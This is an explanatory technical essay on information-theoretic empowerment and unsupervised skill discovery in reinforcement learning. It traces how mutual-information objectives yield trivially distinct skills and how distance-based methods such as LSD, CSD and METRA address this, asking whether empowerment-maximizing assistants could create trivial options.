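# Could assistants that maximize human empowerment create trivial options? Lessons from degenerate skills in reinforcement learning

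## Background: empowerment, mutual information and skill discovery

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much influence an agent's actions can have on what the agent later perceives. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a general drive for animals and robots that could guide an agent with no particular task. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the field, illustrates the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

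More recently, researchers have trained AI assistants to increase a person's empowerment. These assistants are goal-agnostic, meaning that they don't try to infer what the person wants. A related line of research, skill discovery, trains agents to learn varied behaviours without task rewards. The two lines of research share most of their mathematics, so a known weakness of one may also be a weakness of the other.

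### States, actions and policies

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, describes a single agent on an endless floor of square cells. At each time step the agent can go left, right, forward or back, or do nothing. Each of these five options is an *action*. The *state* is the condition of the world at a given moment, which here is the cell the agent occupies. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward.

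Many methods refer to "a later state" without fixing how much later. They use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the agent walks around the grid and stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, the later state is the cell where it stops. With γ = 0.9, there is a 10% chance that this cell is one step ahead, a 9% chance for two steps, 8.1% for three, and so on, with an average of ten steps. A higher γ puts the later state further in the future on average.

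### Mutual information and channel capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely outcomes carries two. The general formula is the entropy, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells you about another. It equals the uncertainty about one variable, less whatever uncertainty remains once you know the other:

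$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

Suppose an agent uses four actions equally often. If each action always leads to its own distinct outcome, the mutual information between action and outcome is 2 bits, because uncertainty about the outcome is 2 bits before the action is known and 0 afterward. If all four actions lead to the same outcome, the mutual information is 0. If two actions lead to one outcome and two to another, it is 1 bit. Noise also lowers mutual information. With two actions used equally often, each having its intended effect 90% of the time and the other's effect otherwise, it is about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

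The formula can also be read from right to left, as the number of bits about the action that an observer can recover from the outcome alone.

Mutual information also depends on how often the agent uses each action. If an agent always picks the first of its four actions, an observer has nothing to infer and the mutual information is 0, even though the other three actions would have led to different outcomes. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information between actions and outcomes that any choice of action probabilities can achieve. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) gives a small example with three behaviours, of which one always leads to state 1 and the other two always lead to state 2. An agent that uses each behaviour a third of the time gets 0.92 bits. An agent that uses the first half the time, and splits the other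 half between the remaining two in any proportion, gets 1 bit. This is the capacity, because the three behaviours lead to only two distinct states.

### Empowerment as a count of distinguishable outcomes

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to the later state of its environment, as the agent's sensor registers it. For a sequence $A^n$ of n actions and the sensor reading $S_{t+n}$ after the last of them,

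$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

The maximum only scores the agent's current situation. Salge and colleagues stress that an empowerment-driven agent does not follow the action probabilities that achieve the maximum. It works out how it *could* affect the world from various places, then heads for the places where it could affect the world most.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states that the sensor can tell apart. Each action sequence has exactly one result, so knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the result, and $H(S \mid A) = 0$. This leaves $H(S)$, the uncertainty about where the agent ends up, which is largest when every reachable result is equally likely. The agent can always make the results equally likely by choosing one action sequence for each result and picking among those sequences with equal probability.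 With N results, the entropy is then $\log_2 N$.

On the endless grid, the agent can reach 5 cells in one step, which gives $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 action sequences but reach only 13 different cells, because some sequences, such as left-then-right and right-then-left, end in the same cell. Sequences that end in the same cell count once, so two steps give $\log_2 13$, or 3.70 bits. Five steps allow 3,125 sequences and reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits.

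Empowerment therefore depends heavily on what the sensor registers. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand is different from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if the sensor reports only which page is showing, but different results if it also reports the feeling of the hand. In their grid experiments, they added a box that the agent could push but had no use for. When the sensor registered the box's position, five-step empowerment near the box rose from 5.93 to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 combinations of agent and box positions. When the sensor did not register the box, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere.

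Klyubin and colleagues regarded this indifference as the measure's main advantage, because it lets one formula apply to any agent in any environment, whatever the states mean. They also acknowledged that if an animal living in darkness can produce a flash that its own eyes detect, selection for empowerment will keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful in the ordinary sense. The definition is still used in much the same form. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the sensor an explicit part of the formula, as a matrix. Someone has to choose this matrix, which determines the components of the state that the agent seeks to control.

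### Skill discovery and the discriminator

In the original definition, the agent fixes its actions in advance and carries them out without observing the results. Gregor and colleagues objected that this underestimates an agent's influence in a noisy world, where a sensible agent watches what happens and corrects itself. They built a grid in which a wrong move sends the agent to a trap and valid moves sometimes fail. An agent that commits to a sequence soon loses track of its position and falls in, so the original measure assigns the open area little empowerment, even though an agent that observes its position can cross safely. They proposed replacing the action sequence with a code that selects a whole policy.

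Skill discovery usually trains a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ that takes a code *z* as input. Each code selects one behaviour, called a skill. The agent draws a code at random at the start of each episode and keeps it to the end, which *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes as still typical. Training maximizes $I(S;Z)$, the mutual information between the code Z and the states S that the agent visits. If the mutual information is high, an observer who sees where the agent went can tell which code it was following.

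Computing $I(S;Z)$ directly would require $p(z \mid s)$, the true probability of each code given a state, and this depends on how often every skill visits every state. The way around it is to train a second model, the discriminator $q(z \mid s)$, to guess the code from the state. Wherever the true probability should appear, the guess takes its place:

$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)]$$

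The two sides differ by the average of $\log p(z \mid s) - \log q(z \mid s)$. This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions that is never negative. A poor discriminator can therefore only underestimate the mutual information, and the bound is exact when the discriminator's probabilities match the true ones. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) had already used a bound of this kind, due to Barber and Agakov, to estimate empowerment from images, because the standard exact algorithm works by enumeration and the computation it requires grows exponentially.

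The right-hand side also serves as a reward. Suppose there are four equally likely codes, so that $-\log_2 p(z)$ is 2. If the agent reaches a state from which the discriminator gives the right code a probability of 1, the reward is 2 bits. At a probability of 0.9, the reward is 1.85. At 0.25, which is chance level, it is 0. If the discriminator makes a confident wrong guess and gives the right code a probability of only 0.01, the reward is −4.64. The policy learns to visit states that reveal its code while the discriminator learns to infer the code from those states, and the two improve together.

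Gregor and colleagues tried this with 30 codes on a noisy grid, where the highest possible average reward is $\log_2 30$, or 4.9 bits. The codes came to stand for different, compact patches of the grid. The best-known version is *Diversity is All You Need*, by Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018). They kept the code probabilities uniform because Gregor's method, which learns those probabilities, soon sampled only a handful of skills in their tests. They applied the discriminator to every state instead of just the last one, and added a bonus for acting as randomly as possible while remaining identifiable. Simulated robots trained this way learned to run, hop and flip without any reward for doing so. But the reward depends only on how well the discriminator can identify the skill, and a small difference between states can be enough. In *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*,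 Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) found that a simulated ant trained with the same kind of objective learned to strike various poses on the spot.

### The two problems side by side

An assistant that works by empowerment tries to increase the person's empowerment rather than its own. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person facing a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person through or clear a path so they can walk. The paper's assistant is rewarded for clearing the path, because this increases the number of places the person can reach by their own actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) bases empowerment on $I(a^H; s^+ \mid s)$, the mutual information between the person's current action $a^H$ and a discounted later state $s^+$, given the current state *s*. It computes this under the person's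 actual behaviour rather than the best possible behaviour, and calls the discounted sum over time *effective empowerment*.

| | Skill discovery | Assistance by empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a code, drawn at random | an action, chosen by the person |
| Outcome | states the agent visits | later states of the shared environment |
| What the learner changes | its own behaviour under each code | how the environment responds to the person |
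| Quantity to maximize | $I(S;Z)$ | $I(a^H; s^+ \mid s)$ |

In skill discovery, an agent aims to act so that an observer who sees only later states can infer which code it was following. An assistant that maximizes human empowerment tries to make a person's actions inferable in the same way.

Several authors have noticed parts of this correspondence. Eysenbach and colleagues describe their objective as the empowerment of an agent whose actions are skills, and *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) uses "empowerment" and "mutual information skill learning" interchangeably. In practice, skill discovery and effective empowerment also both omit the maximum over input probabilities that the 2005 definition of empowerment requires. Skill discovery usually fixes the code probabilities, and effective empowerment takes the person's habits as they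 are.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, come closest to making the full comparison between skill discovery and human empowerment. They classify objectives in this family partly by who holds the hidden variable, and they identify a difference between the two problems. Swapping the meanings of two inputs leaves the mutual information unchanged. This doesn't matter to an agent that swaps skill codes 3 and 7, because the codes were arbitrary, but a person who presses "left" and goes right has lost something.

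Empowerment ignores exact duplicates, but not trivial differences. In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person and another leads to the same place as a third, so opening all four adds nothing to opening the two useful ones. But if the redundant door led to a spot one pace away from the other's, and the sensor could tell the spots apart, it would count as a full extra outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which a board of switches irrelevant to every goal the person might have gives 9 bits of empowerment, while help that puts all of those goals within reach gives 3.7.

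Could an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment create trivial options, meaning outcomes that the objective counts as distinct even though the differences don't matter to the person? Skill discovery has a similar problem, and one remedy is to reward outcomes for being far apart, not merely distinguishable. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) calls methods that do this distance-maximizing. Does the remedy still work when the distance has to reflect what people care about?

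## Skills that are distinguishable but trivially different

A simulated ant can reach the highest possible value of $I(S;Z)$, the mutual information between codes and states, by striking a different pose for each code or by running in a different direction for each code. Both behaviors score equally on the objective, and in many experiments training has produced skills resembling the poses.

### Why the size of a difference doesn't count

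A robot might have two skill codes that it uses equally often. Under the first code it always stops at one spot, and under the second it always stops 1 cm away. Before measuring where the robot stopped, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the code. Measuring the position to the nearest millimetre removes all of that uncertainty, so $I(S;Z)$ is 1 bit.

If the two spots are 10 m apart instead, the observer still starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and ends with none, so the answer is still 1 bit. The training reward is also 1 bit in both cases, once the discriminator assigns probability 1 to the correct code. No pair of skills can score higher, because the code contains only 1 bit of information.

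Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that $I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z)$ for any invertible function f. Such a function gives each state a new label from which the state can be recovered, so the probability of each code given the label is the same as it was given the state. The mutual information therefore stays the same when all positions are multiplied by 1,000, which turns 1 cm into 10 m, or when the cells of a grid are shuffled at random, which scrambles the distances between them.

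Distance does matter when noise makes outcomes hard to tell apart. Suppose the robot's stopping points scatter around their targets with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If two targets are 1 cm apart, their stopping points overlap heavily, and the mutual information is only about 0.16 bits. At 10 cm apart it is almost exactly 1 bit, and going from 10 cm to 10 m adds almost nothing. (This is consistent with the invariance rule, because rescaling the states rescales their noise too.) The objective therefore rewards separation only until the outcomes are reliably distinguishable.

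### Many optima, and the easiest one

If the objective ignores scale, infinitely many sets of skills maximize it. Park and colleagues argued in 2022 that training will usually find the set that is easiest to learn. They analysed continuous codes $z$, for which the discriminator guesses $\mu(s)$ and the reward is, up to a constant, $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - \mu(s)\rVert^2$. This reward is highest when the guess equals the code. The policy can achieve that on the ant by holding the legs at angles that depend on the code, so that the discriminator can infer the code from the angles alone. Running takes coordinated leg movements over many steps and earns no more reward once the angles reveal the code.

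Eysenbach and colleagues warned in 2018 that a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. To address this, they used the bonus for acting as randomly as possible. A skill that acts randomly drifts around, so it must stay in states far from those of other skills to remain identifiable.

They worked out the bonus's effect on a square grid with two skills. With the bonus, it is close to optimal for each skill to wander over its own half of the grid, and the shortfall shrinks as the grid grows. Without the bonus, any arrangement in which the two skills never share a cell is optimal, including that one and one where each skill stays in a single cell. The bonus works by adding noise, so it forces only as much separation as the noise requires. It may also do less for a robot with many joints, which can act quite randomly by shaking in place.

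### What happened to the Ant and the HalfCheetah

Park and colleagues tested two mutual-information methods, Eysenbach and colleagues' method, usually called DIAYN, and DADS, from *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019). DADS uses the same kind of mutual information but reverses the direction of prediction, so its model predicts the next state from the code. The reward is high when a transition is predictable under the current code and unlikely under the others.

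The tests used standard simulated robots, including the four-legged Ant and the HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. Episodes lasted 200 steps, and training ran for 2 million episodes. To reduce the effect of differences in units, the researchers rescaled every state coordinate using statistics from 10,000 runs of a random policy. They repeated each experiment eight times. On the Ant, each code was a pair of numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

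Both methods learned static postures rather than walking, even when their codes had five numbers instead of two. In an appendix, the researchers also measured $\lVert s_T - s_0\rVert$, the distance between the first and last states of an episode across all the rescaled coordinates. On both the Ant and the HalfCheetah, the DIAYN and DADS skills changed the state less than a random policy did.

A random policy is roughly where training begins, so training had reduced movement. The invariance argument doesn't predict this by itself, because an objective that scores large and small differences the same rewards neither more movement nor less. Park and colleagues attribute the reduction to predictability, because the code is easier to recover from a robot that holds still than from one that stumbles about.

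Static poses aren't inevitable, though. In the original DIAYN experiments, where the discriminator received the full state, the HalfCheetah learned to run forward and backward at various speeds. The Ant learned to jump and to walk along curves, though never in a straight line. The objective doesn't determine whether skills are static or moving, but details of the training can, and the two sets of experiments differ in several of these. Eysenbach and colleagues used a fixed list of codes and a fixed weight on the randomness bonus, while Park and colleagues used continuous codes and let the Ant's weight adjust automatically. Neither paper isolates which difference matters.

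### When more training makes the skills less useful

Park and colleagues also tested whether the skills helped with a later task. In CheetahHurdle, the HalfCheetah has to run forward and jump over evenly spaced hurdles, earning 1 point for each one it clears. They first trained eight skills without any task reward and froze them. They then trained a controller to pick one of the eight every 25 steps, with the hurdle points as its reward. They did this with skills from 500,000 episodes of skill training and again with skills from 2 million.

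The controller did worse with DIAYN and DADS skills that had trained for longer. The authors attribute this mainly to the skills drifting toward predictable poses and away from running and jumping. With their own method, which rewards distance travelled, longer skill training improved the controller's performance.

This is evidence of overoptimization, which means pushing a measure past the point where raising it improves the goal it stands for. Here the measure is $I(S;Z)$ and the goal is a varied and useful set of skills. If the early skills had only been undertrained, another 1.5 million episodes should have helped, or at worst done nothing. The same robot improved with extra training under a different objective, so long training isn't harmful in general. The most likely cause is the objective that DIAYN and DADS were optimizing.

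The evidence is limited because it compares only two points in training, and the authors report a decline on only one of three tasks. The other two tasks had the Ant turn to a target orientation. Calling the decline overoptimization also assumes that the mutual information rose or at least held steady between the two points. But the result fits well with the measurements of movement. Both suggest that optimization had removed useful behaviour that the objective didn't reward.

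### Showing the discriminator only x-y coordinates

Eysenbach and colleagues noted a workaround from the start, which is to give the discriminator only part of the state. The Ant's state has 111 numbers, and in one experiment they gave the discriminator only the position of the Ant's centre of mass. The resulting skills did better on a task where the Ant had to visit five waypoints in order. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* named this restriction the x-y prior and applied it to both its own method and DIAYN in its Ant comparisons. DIAYN needed it to produce competitive navigation skills.

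The restriction changes the objective from $I(S;Z)$ to $I(f(S);Z)$, where f keeps the position and discards the rest. Many poses share one position, so f isn't invertible and the invariance rule no longer guarantees the same score. An ant that strikes eight poses on one spot now scores 0 bits instead of 3, and it has to go to different places for its skills to be identifiable.

DIAYN's skills can spread out well when only position can vary. Park and colleagues trained it on a point that moves freely over an empty plane, in ten-step episodes, and the resulting skills reached every goal within the range covered in training. On the Ant and the Humanoid, however, the skills DIAYN learned with the x-y prior still didn't travel as far as those learned with the distance-based method. The prior makes only differences in position count, without requiring them to be large.

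Mutual information doesn't rank a change of place above a change of posture, so the engineers built that priority into the workaround by hand, much as the designer of an empowerment-driven agent chooses what its sensor registers. But a discriminator that receives only positions gives no credit for learning to flip or turn on the spot. Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) add in *Explore, Discover and Learn* that the method can't express finer preferences, such as learning to move only in certain directions.

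The right coordinates also depend on the robot. When Park and colleagues trained DIAYN in 2023 on a robot arm with an object in front of it, the skills moved the gripper and ignored the object. Someone would have to know to keep the object's position in that case. *Constrained Skill Discovery* (2024) reports that restrictions of this kind remain common in work on walking robots and describes them as a strong inductive bias, meaning an assumption built into the learner.

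### Two causes

Campos and colleagues distinguish flaws in the information-theoretic objective from flaws that arise when researchers adapt it to practical training. Both kinds of flaw can produce trivial skills.

Mutual information gives small and large differences between skills the same score once the skills are reliably distinguishable. This is a property of the objective, so a perfect discriminator and unlimited training wouldn't change it.

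Training also favours predictable, familiar states over unexplored ones. Campos and colleagues derive this from the reward. With N equally likely skills, a skill earns $\log N$ in a state that only it visits, which is 3.3 bits for ten skills. In a state that no skill has visited, the discriminator has no data, and if its predictions are at chance level, the reward is 0.

A skill that moves to unfamiliar states therefore loses 3.3 bits, even if those states would identify it perfectly once the discriminator had trained on them. In practice the penalty can be smaller, because discriminators extrapolate. In the paper's plots, a trained discriminator had divided up parts of a maze that no skill had reached.

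A discriminator can be uncertain which skill an agent is following because two skills visit the same states, or because it has had too little training data. The usual reward penalizes the agent in both cases, even though only the first is a fault in the skills and the second disappears with more visits. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) calls this problem pessimistic exploration. Its method trains several discriminators and gives the agent a bonus where they disagree, since disagreement is a sign of missing data. Agents trained this way learned more skills in a small grid world and in a suite of 57 Atari games.

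They count skills as 2 to the power of the average reward in bits, so a reward of 3 bits means eight skills. They also concede that the benefit of a higher count isn't obvious. The count is only the estimated mutual information in another form, so eight poses count as much as eight ways of running. Their bonus rewards reaching unfamiliar states, but it doesn't reward large differences between skills more than small ones.

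Unpredictability also deters agents from some movements, even in familiar states. For example, DADS discourages the HalfCheetah from flipping because the landing is hard to predict.

The two causes are hard to separate by experiment. Campos and colleagues trained ten skills in a 10-by-10 maze with narrow passages, where the state was only the agent's position, so skills could not differ by pose. Most skills still stayed in the first room, within the area that an untrained policy covers. Campos and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on new states. But ten skills in ten different parts of one room already reach the maximum of 3.3 bits, so leaving the room would not increase the objective even without the penalty.

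The paper's proposed method did cover the maze. It first fixes the set of states to divide among the skills, and here an oracle supplied states from all over the maze. High mutual information is therefore compatible with broad coverage, but the coverage came from the choice of states.

The first cause follows from the definition of mutual information, so it also applies to an assistant that maximizes a person's effective empowerment. The second depends on how the learner estimates mutual information and what data it trains on, so it has to be checked for each method.

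### Later studies

The main demonstrations date from 2020 to 2022, and newer work has mostly reproduced them. In *METRA* (2023), Park, Rybkin and Levine ran DIAYN and DADS eight times each and again found that they covered little ground. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025), both methods produced clearly distinct paths through a maze but never reached its far corner. A third method, which mainly rewards visiting many different states, covered the maze best, but its skills' paths were mixed together. *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (2025) reports that DIAYN and DADS struggled to get past the first corner of its maps.

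All of these papers promoted a competing method, so they may not have tuned the older ones well. They also measured coverage, which would be low under either cause.

The explanation has held up better than the methods. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) still uses mutual information, but only to keep skills distinct enough for a person to select and control. According to its appendix, the objective is largely satisfied once skills are distinguishable, and a complex body has many distinguishable movements that are neither coherent nor useful. The paper relies on competitive games to make the behaviour worthwhile.

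*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024), a defence of mutual information co-written by Eysenbach, provides the most important qualification. Its method learns a representation of states by maximizing a bound on mutual information, and performs about as well as METRA, a leading metric-aware method, on most tasks. But the reward that trains the policy leaves out one term of that bound. When the researchers restored the term, so that the policy maximized the full bound, the method failed to discover skills on the Ant.

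## Adding a distance between states, and the dispute over why it helps

A metric-aware objective rewards an agent for reaching outcomes that are far apart under a specified distance, so a simulated ant earns more reward by running 10 m than by shifting a leg. Seohong Park and co-authors published three such methods, LSD, CSD and METRA, in 2022 and 2023. All three use the same reward formula and differ mainly in the distance. Zheng and colleagues agree that METRA works but argue that mutual information can explain most of its success without reference to a distance.

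### LSD: dropping a penalty and adding a limit

LSD stands for Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery. Each skill code $z$ is a vector, such as a pair of numbers, and a neural network $\phi$ turns each state into a vector of the same size, called its representation. Park and colleagues began in 2022 with the mutual information between the code and the last state of an episode. They let the discriminator's guess at the code be the change in the representation, $\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$. The resulting reward splits into three parts:

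$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - (\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))\rVert^2 = (\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\rVert^2 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$$

The product $(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z$ is large when the representation changes in the direction of the code. The squared length of the change penalizes change in any direction, so the reward peaks when the change equals the code, and any further change lowers it. The last term doesn't depend on behaviour.

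LSD keeps the product and drops the penalty. The product alone would be useless as an objective, because the network could raise it without any movement by multiplying every representation by 1,000. LSD therefore adds a limit:

$$\max_{\pi,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert \le \lVert x-y\rVert \;\text{ for all states } x, y$$

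The representations of two states can never be further apart than the states themselves, a property called 1-Lipschitz. When the code has length 1, the product can't exceed the length of the change in the representation, which can't exceed $\lVert s_T - s_0\rVert$. An episode can therefore score 5 only if the robot's state has changed by at least 5.

If the two equally likely codes for the robot in the previous section are +1 and −1, its average score is half the difference between the representations of its two stopping points. This is at most half the distance between the points. The mutual information is 1 bit whether the points are 1 cm or 10 m apart, but the maximum score rises from 0.005 m to 5 m.

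The total change over an episode is the sum of the changes at each step, so LSD can pay its reward one step at a time:

$$r = (\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t))^\top z$$

This makes static poses much less rewarding. Under DIAYN, an ant that holds a distinctive pose collects the full reward at every step, because every state reveals the code. Under LSD, it earns reward only while it moves into the pose.

In the paper's tests, LSD covered more of the state space than earlier methods on five simulated robots and earned the highest final rewards on seven later tasks.

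### CSD: measuring distance by difficulty

Euclidean (straight-line) distance gives every coordinate of the state equal weight. When Park and colleagues trained LSD in 2023 on a robot arm with an object in front of it, the skills moved the gripper rather than the object, as DIAYN's had. Moving the gripper 10 cm adds as much distance as pushing the object 10 cm but is easier to learn.

They first showed that the limit on $\phi$ can use any non-negative function $d(x,y)$ in place of $\lVert x-y\rVert$. $d$ doesn't have to be a proper distance, which must be the same in both directions and can't be shortened by a detour. Every such $d$ has a corresponding proper distance (strictly a pseudometric, which may give two different states a distance of zero) that never exceeds $d$ and imposes the same limit.

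Their method, Controllability-Aware Skill Discovery (CSD), uses a distance that is larger for transitions that the robot's current skills rarely produce. A second network learns to predict the next state from the current one, giving an average prediction $\mu(s)$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma(s)$ for the uncertainty around it. The distance is

$$d(s,s') = (s'-\mu(s))^\top\, \Sigma(s)^{-1}\, (s'-\mu(s))$$

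Suppose the network usually predicts the gripper's position to within 1 cm and the object's to within 1 mm, because the object rarely moves. Ending up 1 cm from the predicted position then counts as a distance of 1 for the gripper and 100 for the object. Once the skills push the object regularly, predictions of its position become less certain, and the same push counts for less. Training then shifts towards whatever is still hard.

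CSD learned to push the object in many directions, although nobody had told it which coordinates described the object.

### METRA: from the Wasserstein dependency measure to a reward

METRA, or Metric-Aware Abstraction, derives the same reward from a general measure of dependence. Mutual information compares two distributions. One is $p(s,z)$, which describes how states and codes occur together. The other is $p(s)p(z)$, which describes how they would occur if the code had no influence on the state. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and it takes no account of how far apart states are. Park and colleagues replaced it with the Wasserstein distance $\mathcal{W}$:

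$$I_{\mathcal{W}}(S;Z) = \mathcal{W}\big(p(s,z),\; p(s)p(z)\big)$$

This is the Wasserstein dependency measure. If each distribution were a pile of sand, the Wasserstein distance would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it travels. Moving two outcomes further apart therefore raises the measure.

Computing the least work directly is hard, but a standard theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, gives an equivalent form:

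$$I_{\mathcal{W}}(S;Z) = \sup_{f}\;\big(\bar{f}_{\text{true}} - \bar{f}_{\text{random}}\big)$$

Here $f$ assigns a score to each pair of a state and a code. Its average over true pairs, drawn from $p(s,z)$, is $\bar{f}_{\text{true}}$, and its average over random pairs, drawn from $p(s)p(z)$, is $\bar{f}_{\text{random}}$. The function $f$ must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning its scores can't change faster than the distance does.

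The authors then simplify by considering only the last state and setting $f(s,z) = \phi(s)^\top z$. For random pairs, the average score is the average representation times the average code, which is zero if the codes average to zero, so only $\mathbb{E}[\phi(s_T)^\top z]$ remains. Subtracting $\phi(s_0)^\top z$ doesn't change this average, because the starting state is independent of the code. The result is LSD's objective, with the distance still to be chosen, so the authors describe LSD and CSD as special cases that use Euclidean distance or a rescaled version of it.

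METRA's own choice is temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. It might seem that the algorithm would have to find the shortest path between every pair of states. But if no single step changes the representation by more than 1, then *k* steps can't change it by more than *k*, so it is enough to limit single steps:

$$\max_{\pi,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t))^\top z\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\phi(s')-\phi(s)\rVert \le 1 \;\text{ for adjacent } s, s'$$

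If the two-code robot covers 1 cm per step, stopping points 1 cm apart are one step apart and score at most 0.5. Stopping points 10 m apart are 1,000 steps apart and can score 500. Similarly, an ant that takes 10 steps to reach a pose and then holds it earns at most 10 over a 200-step episode, while an ant that keeps running in one direction can earn up to 200.

Mutual information ignores how far apart states are because it depends only on which states go with which codes. The invariance described in the previous section isn't enough to explain this, since relabelling the states also leaves temporal distance, the number of steps between them, unchanged. Temporal distance reflects how far apart states are because it depends on how the environment works. This lets METRA learn from camera images, where Euclidean distance between pixels means little.

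The authors acknowledge two restrictions. First, setting $f(s,z) = \phi(s)^\top z$ favours behaviours that move in a straight line through representation space. Second, distances between representations are the same in both directions, but a journey between two states may take longer one way than the other. The shorter direction therefore sets the limit, so a change that takes one step to make and 1,000 to undo counts as one step.

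### What METRA learned

Park and colleagues tested METRA in five simulated environments. The agent received numerical states in Ant and HalfCheetah, but only 64-by-64-pixel images in Quadruped, Humanoid and a kitchen with a robot arm. They counted how many 1-by-1 squares of floor the agent visited over 48 episodes or, in the kitchen, how many of six tasks the arm happened to complete. They repeated each experiment eight times.

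METRA had the best coverage in most environments. Of the 12 methods compared, it was the only one that learned to move around as the Quadruped or the Humanoid from images. LSD learned to move around from numerical states but not from images. Methods that only seek out new states also did poorly on the Ant, which has endless combinations of joint angles to try.

METRA is particularly well suited to covering the floor. With a two-number code, its representation encoded the x and y position of both the Ant and the Humanoid. The Humanoid's position was never an input, but the floor was coloured so that the images revealed it. States at different positions can be more steps apart than states that differ in other ways, and the objective uses a small code for whatever is most spread out in time. With a larger set of separate codes, METRA also learned backflips and some static postures.

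### The challenge from mutual information

Zheng and colleagues split METRA into two parts, the loss that trains the representation and the reward that trains the policy. They argue that the loss is already a form of mutual information maximization. Their starting point is a contrastive estimate, which comes from a model trained to pick true pairs out of mismatched ones. Here a pair consists of a code and a single step from $s$ to $s'$:

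$$I(S,S';Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\, e^{(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z'}\Big]$$

The first average is high when each step matches the code the agent was following. The second is over random codes $z'$. Subtracting it lowers the estimate when a step would match many codes.

METRA's loss contains the same first average, but it limits the length of each step's representation where the contrastive bound has the logarithm. The authors proved that, for short steps, the logarithm is approximately $\lVert\phi(s')-\phi(s)\rVert^2/2d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the code. Both losses therefore penalize long steps. On an Ant with two-dimensional codes, they measured a slope of 0.23 between the logarithm and the squared length, close to the 0.25 that the theory predicts.

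The proof also assumes that METRA limits the length of steps only on average. It omits a cap of 0.001 that METRA's algorithm places on how much a short step can compensate for a long one. With this cap, METRA probably comes closer to limiting every step than the proof assumes. The experiments below are better evidence for the claim than the proof is.

METRA's reward for the policy, however, is only the product $(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$. A reward based on the full bound would also subtract the logarithm. Zheng and colleagues call this omitted part the anti-exploration term and suggest that omitting it is important to METRA's success.

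To see what the term does, suppose the two-code robot's representation is a single number and one step changes it by *r* in the direction of the code. The full bound then gives a reward of $r - \ln\cosh r$, while METRA's version gives *r*.

| Change in the representation, *r* | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with the anti-exploration term | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
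| Reward without it | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The ceiling of 0.69 nats is the natural logarithm of 2, or 1 bit. The robot's codes could carry the same amount no matter how far apart its stopping points were. Without the anti-exploration term, the reward has no ceiling, but it is no longer a lower bound on the mutual information between steps and codes.

The term also discourages movement early in training, when the agent can't yet control its direction. A step of length 1 earns 0.57 in the right direction and −1.43 in the wrong one, so a random step averages −0.43, while standing still earns 0. Without the term, a random step also averages 0, so moving is no worse on average than standing still.

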